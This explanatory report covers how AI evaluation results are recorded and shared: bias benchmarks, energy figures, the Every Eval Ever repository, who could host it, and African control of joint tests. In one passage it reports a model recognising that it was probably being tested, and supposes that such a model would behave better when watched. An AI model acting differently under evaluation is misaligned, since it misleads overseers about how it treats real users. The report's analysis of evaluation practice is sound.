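GPT-3 looks less biased than OPT-175B on CrowS-Pairs but more biased on StereoSet's stereotype score. StereoSet's combined score puts GPT-3 ahead again. For models that favor stereotypes, this combined score equals the language score times (100 − stereotype score) / 50. That gives 77.6 × 39.2 / 50 = 60.8 for GPT-3 and 74.8 × 40.1 / 50 = 60.0 for OPT-175B. GPT-3 scores higher because of its language score, even though it prefers stereotypes slightly more often.

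These gaps could be due to chance. Each CrowS-Pairs score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the two models' scores differ by only 2.3. More questions wouldn't necessarily make the two tests' results agree, because a model could really be worse on one test's set of stereotypes and better on the other's. CrowS-Pairs includes age, disability and physical appearance, while StereoSet covers only gender, race, religion and profession.

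The tests may also measure stereotypes badly. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined both tests in 2021 and found sentences that expressed no clear stereotype and pairs that differed in more than the group they mentioned. Storing the harness, temperature and sample size wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

A repository should report the two scores separately rather than average them into one figure for "bias". It should also record which groups each test covers, whose stereotypes it uses and what the model has to do. Readers could then choose the test closest to their concern, though an employer who wants to screen job applicants might decide that neither is close enough.

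### When the language or setting changes

American crowdworkers wrote the material for both tests in English. A Swahili translation would include American stereotypes that mean little in Kenya and miss stereotypes about Kenyan ethnic groups. Kenyan researchers could write a better test, but comparing its score with the English one would not show in which language the model is more biased. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety benchmarks that work across many languages among the field's persistent challenges.

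Unequal performance is easier to compare. If evaluators ask the same factual questions in good translations, a gap between 90% accuracy in English and 60% in Swahili means much the same for every model. Evaluators still need to check the translations, since a badly worded question can make a model look worse than it is.

Whether a result is acceptable also depends on the setting. A chatbot that gives one toxic reply in a thousand may be tolerable as a tool for adult novelists but not as a tutor for children. Ho, Martin and Tagal argue in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that fixed benchmarks reveal little about how systems perform in the real world or affect different groups. A repository could link a model's benchmark scores to studies of products built on that model. Each study would need to name the product version and its users, so that readers don't apply a finding about one tutor to every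 use of the model.

### Labor and privacy findings

Some social-impact studies are hard to fit into an Every Eval Ever record, which requires a model, a dataset, a metric and a score. Suppose researchers interview people who review violent videos and learn that their employer, a contractor that may work for several developers, gives them too little time to recover. The study concerns the contractor, and its main finding is the workers' explanation of what went wrong.

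The researchers could express some of their findings as numbers, such as the share of workers who earn less than a local living wage. Figures from two studies would be comparable if both defined a living wage and chose interviewees in the same way. But a repository that kept only the pay figure would lose the finding about recovery time. The repository should link to the full study, name the contractor and the developers it works for, and leave the score blank if the study doesn't produce one.

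The numbers from privacy tests depend heavily on the method. An evaluator who gives a model the first 500 words of each document will probably extract more memorized text than one who gives it the first 50. If the first evaluator reports leaks from 3% of documents and the second, testing a different model, reports 1%, the two models may be equally leaky. Counting leaks also gives each one the same weight, although one person's medical record may matter more than a hundred business addresses.

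### What an energy figure includes

In August 2025, Google published two estimates of the electricity that a typical text request to its Gemini apps uses. The first, 0.24 watt-hours, covers the AI chips, other processors and memory, idle backup machines and the data center's overhead. The second, 0.10 watt-hours, covers only the active AI chips.

If a competitor reported 0.15 watt-hours for its active chips alone, it would look more efficient than Gemini at 0.24, a figure that covers more equipment. Gemini's active chips use only 0.10 watt-hours, so the competitor's chips would actually use 50% more electricity. A repository could prevent this mistake by requiring each energy record to state which equipment the figure covers, and by storing both the chip-only figure and the broader one when a company has them.

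Companies that report the electricity used for "a typical request" may mean different things by it. One company's customers might ask for a sentence while another's ask for a whole report. A fixed set of requests would make the systems easier to compare but would reveal less about the electricity each company actually uses.

### Why contribute?

Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but has too little incentive to build alone. They estimate that rerunning the tests behind Every Eval Ever's results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Reusing the results avoids that cost, but most of the savings go to users, while contributors do the work of converting and checking the results.

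The project offers significant contributors co-authorship of papers and offers companies formal partnerships. Co-authorship is valuable to a graduate student but much less so to a civil rights group or a labor investigator. Funders could instead pay evaluators to prepare their results for the repository and make doing so a condition of the grant.

Companies have less reason to contribute. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, found that companies rely heavily on internal evaluations they rarely share. Companies often update these evaluations using records of customers' conversations, which they can't simply publish. The paper recommends that companies publish at least a high-level description of their methods. This would help outsiders judge how a company tests its models, but it wouldn't give them any scores to compare.

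Companies that do contribute may submit only flattering results. Suppose a developer runs a bias test five times, and chance typically moves the score by two points. If it submits only the best run, the reported score will be about 2.3 points better than the model's average. The record could mislead readers even if every field were filled in correctly.

If a developer published nothing on a benchmark, Evaluation Cards leaves the cell empty instead of estimating a score. The EvalEval Coalition says that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information", but readers can't tell from an empty cell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked.

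### Training for the test

A developer could train its model on all 1,508 CrowS-Pairs items and bring its score close to the ideal 50%, but the model might still write warmer reference letters for men than for women. Developers have more reason to train on a public test when a repository draws attention to it.

One remedy is to keep the questions private and change them at random. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes a paper's game-theoretic argument that such tests push developers to improve their models broadly, since they can't prepare for particular questions. But outsiders can't inspect the questions either. Blodgett and colleagues could find the flaws in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet because both were public. An independent panel could inspect private questions under a confidentiality agreement, and the repository could publish old ones after replacing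 them.

Keeping test questions private doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus reports that Claude 4.6 mentioned so often during Apollo Research's evaluation that it might be in a test, that Apollo concluded its results weren't reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A model that recognized a bias test might answer more carefully than it does for ordinary users.

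### AILuminate: one test for everyone

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids many comparison problems by giving every system the same test. Its first full version, released in December 2024, covers twelve kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, defamation and privacy violations. MLCommons keeps about half of the roughly 24,000 prompts private. AI models evaluate the replies, and each system gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

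Most of the grades depend on how a system compares with a reference based on existing models. A system earns "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable replies as the reference. If the reference rate is 2%, systems with rates of 1% and 3% would both be "good", even though the second fails three times as often as the first. An overall grade can also hide a weakness in one category, such as hate speech, if the system does better in the others. Buyers should look at the results for each category as well as the overall grade.

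AILuminate works best for sensitive content. It doesn't measure energy, labor, cost, or whether a model answers ordinary questions less accurately in some languages. Because its categories and grading rules are the same for everyone, it can't reflect every community's view of what is harmful.

### Weval: many tests for different communities

The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, a website where anyone can propose a test. A contributor writes questions and describes what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. The site then puts the questions to several models, and AI graders compare the replies with those criteria. A Kenyan legal aid group, for example, could test how well models advise on local tenancy law without writing its own testing software.

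Weval lets users compare models within one test, but not across tests. If a model scores 80% on the Kenyan group's questions and 70% on an Indian group's, the Indian questions may be harder. Contributors also vary in skill, so somebody has to check whether their criteria are right.

The choice of AI grader can affect the ranking too. The June AI Evaluation Digest describes EUDAIMONIA, a separate test of whether 22 models behave like clingy companions. A Claude model graded every reply, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. Those results may be accurate, but they would be more convincing if human graders and AI graders from other companies had agreed. A repository should store each grader's scores separately, because an average would hide any disagreement.

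### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a plan for a test before collecting the results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, tells evaluators to file their plan in a repository that records the date. They can then run small pilot tests and adjust the plan, as long as they document every change. They add the results at the end.

If a developer had registered all five runs of its bias test, readers would notice that it submitted only one. But preregistration can't reveal tests that were never registered, including any that a dishonest developer ran privately before filing its plan. Preregistration also wouldn't show whether CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet is the better test.

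Few evaluators seem to preregister their evaluations so far. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues found it empty for essentially all 635 benchmarks. A repository could encourage preregistration by marking results that have a preregistered plan and letting readers filter for them.

### Evals Consensus

Evals Consensus is an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's views. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says the organizers preregistered their procedure and sought experts from government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice.

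The first guidance came out by June 2026, after a public consultation. It recommends that evaluators adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organizations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

Shared practices for maintaining benchmarks would fill a gap. *Between Rigor and Reality* found no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, so a repository may keep displaying scores from a test that experts no longer trust. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a benchmark is still in use, but that field was as empty as the one for preregistered plans.

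The guidance is voluntary, so developers can withhold embarrassing results. Agreeing on how to report a bias test also doesn't settle which stereotypes the test should include. Evaluation experts have no special authority on that question, and the people the stereotypes describe should help answer it.

Government institutes have made similar progress on reporting but largely leave readers to interpret the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand their results and use them responsibly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out shared practices for automated tests but excludes the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. An official with one score from CrowS-Pairs and another from StereoSet would still have to decide which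 score matters.

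## Who would run a shared repository, and who would be left out?

No single host would make a shared repository both neutral and permanent. Companies, research institutes and volunteers have all closed or abandoned similar resources, so other organizations need to be able to copy the data and take over. Public money would help, but it would leave open whose idea of harm the repository records. In joint tests by government AI institutes, Kenya supplied tasks and language expertise, while other countries ran the models and controlled the scoring.

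### How Every Eval Ever is governed

The research coalition EvalEval runs Every Eval Ever and stores the data on Hugging Face, a company that is also one of the coalition's three hosts. Batzner and colleagues set out the project's rules, which define three roles. Contributors submit results, software or proposals. Community reviewers are volunteer experts who comment on proposals in their field. Core maintainers check submissions, release new versions of the schema and have the final say on contested decisions.

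Maintainers can approve small changes by themselves, such as adding an optional field. A change that would break existing records starts as a public proposal, which stays open until people resolve their disagreements. If the maintainers can't reach consensus, a majority decides and the change log records the dissenting views. Maintainers could therefore add an optional field for who paid for an evaluation, but making that field compulsory would probably require a public proposal.

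Nobody can alter a record after the repository accepts it, because researchers may already have used it. Suppose a university enters a toxicity rate as 13% and later notices that it should be 31%. The university submits a new record, and the old one stays with a link to its replacement. If the test itself was faulty, the record stays with a retraction notice that gives the reason.

This works well for scores but less well for privacy tests. A file of individual answers could contain a real person's address, and the published rules have no exception allowing maintainers to delete it. European data-protection law can give people a right to have such data erased.

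Batzner and colleagues also explain what would happen if an agent's developers complained that a leaderboard had tested it with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the score, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result, without deciding which run was correct. Nobody had disputed a submission when the paper came out, so the process was untested. A company could try to get every embarrassing score marked as disputed, so maintainers should ask for evidence before marking one.

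The rules also don't require maintainers to step aside when a dispute involves their employer. That matters because the paper's authors include people at Hugging Face, IBM, Meta and Writer, all of which develop models.

### How such resources end

Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018, linked machine-learning papers to software and benchmark results. It joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource", and shut down in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) concludes that a big corporate sponsor doesn't guarantee that a resource will last.

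Accounts differ on how much survived. López-Moreno and colleagues say the shutdown destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old benchmark tables and many links that third parties had contributed. Coursera says the data remain publicly available and the site held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards under an open license. But even a complete copy wouldn't accept corrections or new results.

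Hugging Face said it would continue the work of Papers with Code, which had accepted results from anywhere. But López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face accepts only models that are public on its own platform and work with its supported tests. By June 2026, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, was rebuilding the Papers with Code site with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards. He was checking the results himself, so the new version could stall if he changed jobs.

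Hugging Face has also closed a popular resource of its own, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which it created in 2023 because its researchers couldn't reproduce the scores in other developers' papers. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order, and drew more than two million visitors in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. It had tested over 11,000 models by the time the company archived it, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

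In March 2025, burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on Hugging Face's website and welcomed the many leaderboards that other groups now ran, arguing that sharing the work was more sustainable than depending on one company. One user replied that people who train their own models had lost a way to compare them with everyone else's. Both had a point. The old results are still online, and Every Eval Ever has a converter for results from the leaderboard's second version, but Hugging Face no longer runs the tests.

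Nonprofit and volunteer projects close too. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would stop accepting submissions in mid-May 2025 but planned to keep showing past results. ReScience C, a volunteer-style journal that published attempts to reproduce research, seems to have been inactive since 2019.

A repository can prepare for this by regularly publishing complete copies under a license that lets anyone reuse them. Another organization should also check that it can load a copy and run the site. This protects the old results, but somebody still has to pay people to review new ones.

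### Five possible hosts

The table gives the main strengths and weaknesses of each kind of host. Most entries are judgments about what is likely, since few of these hosts have run a repository of this kind.

| Host | Neutrality | Money | Permanence | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition on a company's platform | Members and the platform may develop models | Low costs, but much unpaid work | The company can change its priorities | Volunteers may have no lawyers |
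| University | Few products to protect, but may take industry money | Grants, which end | A library can keep data after a research team leaves | Has lawyers, but may avoid an expensive dispute |
| Standards body | Depends on how much power companies have in it | Members' fees | Often outlasts a research project | Companies that pay fees may threaten to leave or sue |
| Government institute | Independent of companies, but not of politicians | Public budget | A new government can close or redirect it | Often better protected from lawsuits, with stricter duties on personal data |
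| International network | No single government controls it | Members must agree on who pays | Members can withdraw | Someone must decide which country's law applies |

A university would have the fewest obvious conflicts of interest, provided its funding doesn't come mainly from AI developers. The University of California, Irvine, already hosts a similar repository, where a leading machine-learning journal encourages authors to deposit datasets. A standards body would be better at getting companies to agree on a format. An industry consortium might hesitate to publish results that embarrass its members.

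The main problem with a government host is politics. An administration hostile to bias research could stop an agency from publishing the results. An international network would spread that risk, but its members can lose interest. The United States helped lead the first joint test by government AI institutes in November 2024, had only a minor recorded role in the second and took no part in the third.

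López-Moreno and colleagues would rather have journals and conferences record independent checks, so that the checks appear next to the original paper and don't depend on a separate website. That could work for academic bias tests, but it would do little for energy figures or system cards, which developers seldom publish in journals.

The legal risk depends partly on what the repository stores. A developer might sue over a false score, a benchmark's owner over copied questions, and a private person over a leaked address. Scores and settings carry much less risk than full sets of answers, so a host could publish the scores and restrict access to sensitive files. For security, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly recommends being as open as possible but withholding details such as weapons-related test data and methods for defeating safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation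 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Dividing the work seems safer than choosing one host. For example, a coalition could manage the schema while a university library and a public archive each keep a full copy.

### Why evaluation might need public money

Governments pay for standard weights and measures because everyone benefits from them and no single company would profit enough to maintain them. The same public-good argument applies to evaluation results. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate of the cost of rerunning about 230,000 tests is $221,000, so ten research groups that each needed all the results would save more than $2 million by reusing them.

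In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use an economic model to make a similar argument about benchmarks. The best investment for society maximizes the total value of a valid benchmark minus its cost. A private producer pays the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the value, so it invests less than that.

Suppose spending *I* million dollars on a benchmark creates 20√*I* million dollars of value for all its users. The best investment for society is $100 million, which creates $200 million of value. A company that captures a fifth of the value receives only 4√*I* million dollars and makes the most profit by spending $4 million. These numbers are invented, and the model can't show how large the real shortfall in investment is.

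The spending also has to continue. In the model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best AI models can do. Once every AI model answers it correctly, it no longer distinguishes between them, and writing new ones requires increasingly scarce experts. Esposito and Zhang's data on this scarcity come from micro1, a platform for expert labor that could benefit if benchmark makers hired more experts.

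This part of the argument applies better to tests of ability than to tests of social impacts. If every model stops producing slurs, a toxicity test may no longer rank them, but it can still detect a later model that produces them. Public money may matter more for languages and communities that commercial benchmark makers ignore.

Esposito and Zhang want public or quasi-public funding with independent governance. They would keep test questions private while they are in use and publish the procedures for writing and scoring them. A public repository could hold the scores and procedures for such tests.

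### Could an official repository fix one view of harm?

If a government paid for one official repository, buyers and regulators might assume that its categories covered everything important. For example, a Kenyan team led by the company Qhala criticized HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical advice, for neglecting tropical diseases, making Western assumptions about medical care and relying on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence. A model that gave poor advice about malaria could therefore do very well in an official ranking based on HealthBench.

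This is a good argument against letting one body choose the tests, but not against public funding. A government could pay for storage and staff while the repository accepted competing tests and let outsiders propose categories.

Even an open repository can favor the people who designed it. Every Eval Ever's schema gives a piece of information its own field only if an existing source reports it, most contributors consider it necessary, and they expect others to be able to report it. Other information goes into free-form details or is left out. None of the institutions listed for the paper's authors is in Africa, and most contributors might not see the need for a field recording which Kenyan ethnic groups a bias test covers, even if it would be useful in Kenya.

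### Who controls African evaluations

Adan and colleagues developed a framework for examining this kind of problem in terms of power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes authority over the test's design, such as the choice of harms and scoring rules, and over infrastructure, such as computing and model access. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to describe. Independence means that evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue without someone else's approval.

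The researchers looked at more than 200 sources and selected twelve African projects, which they sorted into three groups:

| Group | Who had control | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design | Two international joint tests, a medical chatbot study, a fetal ultrasound study |
| Dependent innovation | Africans led the design but lacked their own infrastructure | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench, the HealthBench critique, a review of AI in universities |
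| Constrained independence | Africans led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure | Sunbird AI, Lelapa AI, SAfriSenti |

Lack of computing power doesn't explain every case. In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona designed and ran the analysis on one ordinary graphics card. The paper lists ten co-authors from African institutions but credits them only with collecting images.

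Projects in which Africans controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues include the ability to run tests in their definition of independence. They also count a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a company's computing credits as only partly the evaluator's own. That helps explain why they rated Sunbird, which had a grant, more independent than Lelapa, which used free credits from Microsoft. The distinction is reasonable during a project, because the company can withdraw its credits, but grants also run out eventually.

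### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes to find out whether rich countries had similar problems. The table shows each institute's main role. Institutes that led a test also ran models in it. Those that "contributed" helped in other ways, such as translation or analysis, and there is no record of them running any models.

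| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada and Kenya | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed |

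In February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The participating institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the annotation guide and built the scoring tool. Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They found that models sometimes gave part of a harmful instruction even when they added a disclaimer.

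Kenya had a larger role that July, when the institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan staff wrote the ten fraud and phishing tasks, and Singapore ran them. Australia, France and South Korea also designed new parts of the exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors of both reports, but co-authorship doesn't give them control over the work. If a new model came out the following month and Kenya wanted to know whether it writes convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili, the institute would need access to the model, computing and the scoring tools. The published records show no right for the institute to reuse what it had helped build.

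A good reason to let one institute run everything is that different software can produce different scores for the same model. But members can also run their own tests, as Japan and Australia did in February 2025 alongside Singapore's main tests.

Reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and Kenya or Canada may have chosen not to run models. Speakers' lack of control over the tools can't be the whole explanation for poor scoring, such as the unreliable scoring of Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in July. In February, the automatic scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often on Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead that exercise.

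### What would give participants control

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions for future joint tests:

| Part of the framework | What participants should have | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Leadership of at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met |
| Infrastructure | Their own access to models and computing | Not met |
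| Access | Written terms that last several years | Not shown in public records |
| Adequacy | Tasks that reflect local risks, and automatic scorers checked in each language | Partly met |
| Independence | The right to publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met |

They also want international bodies and governments to fund lasting African institutions that have their own computing resources and the authority to set priorities. More access on existing terms could increase participation without reducing dependence.

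An African group that only uploads results to a shared repository is in much the same position as Kenya was in the joint tests. It would have more control if its members could become maintainers, define fields for their own tests and keep a working copy of the data. Every Eval Ever lets contributors become maintainers, but people without paid time for the work are less likely to do so.

### The network's advice to evaluators

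The same network of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's decisions, and record the model version, provider, test code version and all relevant settings. Evaluators who followed this advice would supply much of the information missing from Every Eval Ever.

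The guidance says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may change the prompts for each model to find out the best it can do. A repository should record whether they did this, since a score from an adjusted prompt isn't comparable with one from a standard prompt.

Evaluators who adjust prompts should do so on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test. That would leave only two or three of Kenya's ten tasks for the final test.

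The network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. A companion paper from France's institute, which AISI summarizes, advises them to identify the decision their results will inform and to start with a small test. This could keep a small team from wasting its budget, but the team would still need computing power and access to a model.

The guidance doesn't cover designing new tests, so an evaluator in Nairobi who followed it could run and document a benchmark well but would still be using someone else's list of harms. The Uhura team had this problem when it translated English benchmarks into six African languages. The network plans to focus next on AI agents, so advice on designing tests for local harms may have to come from elsewhere.
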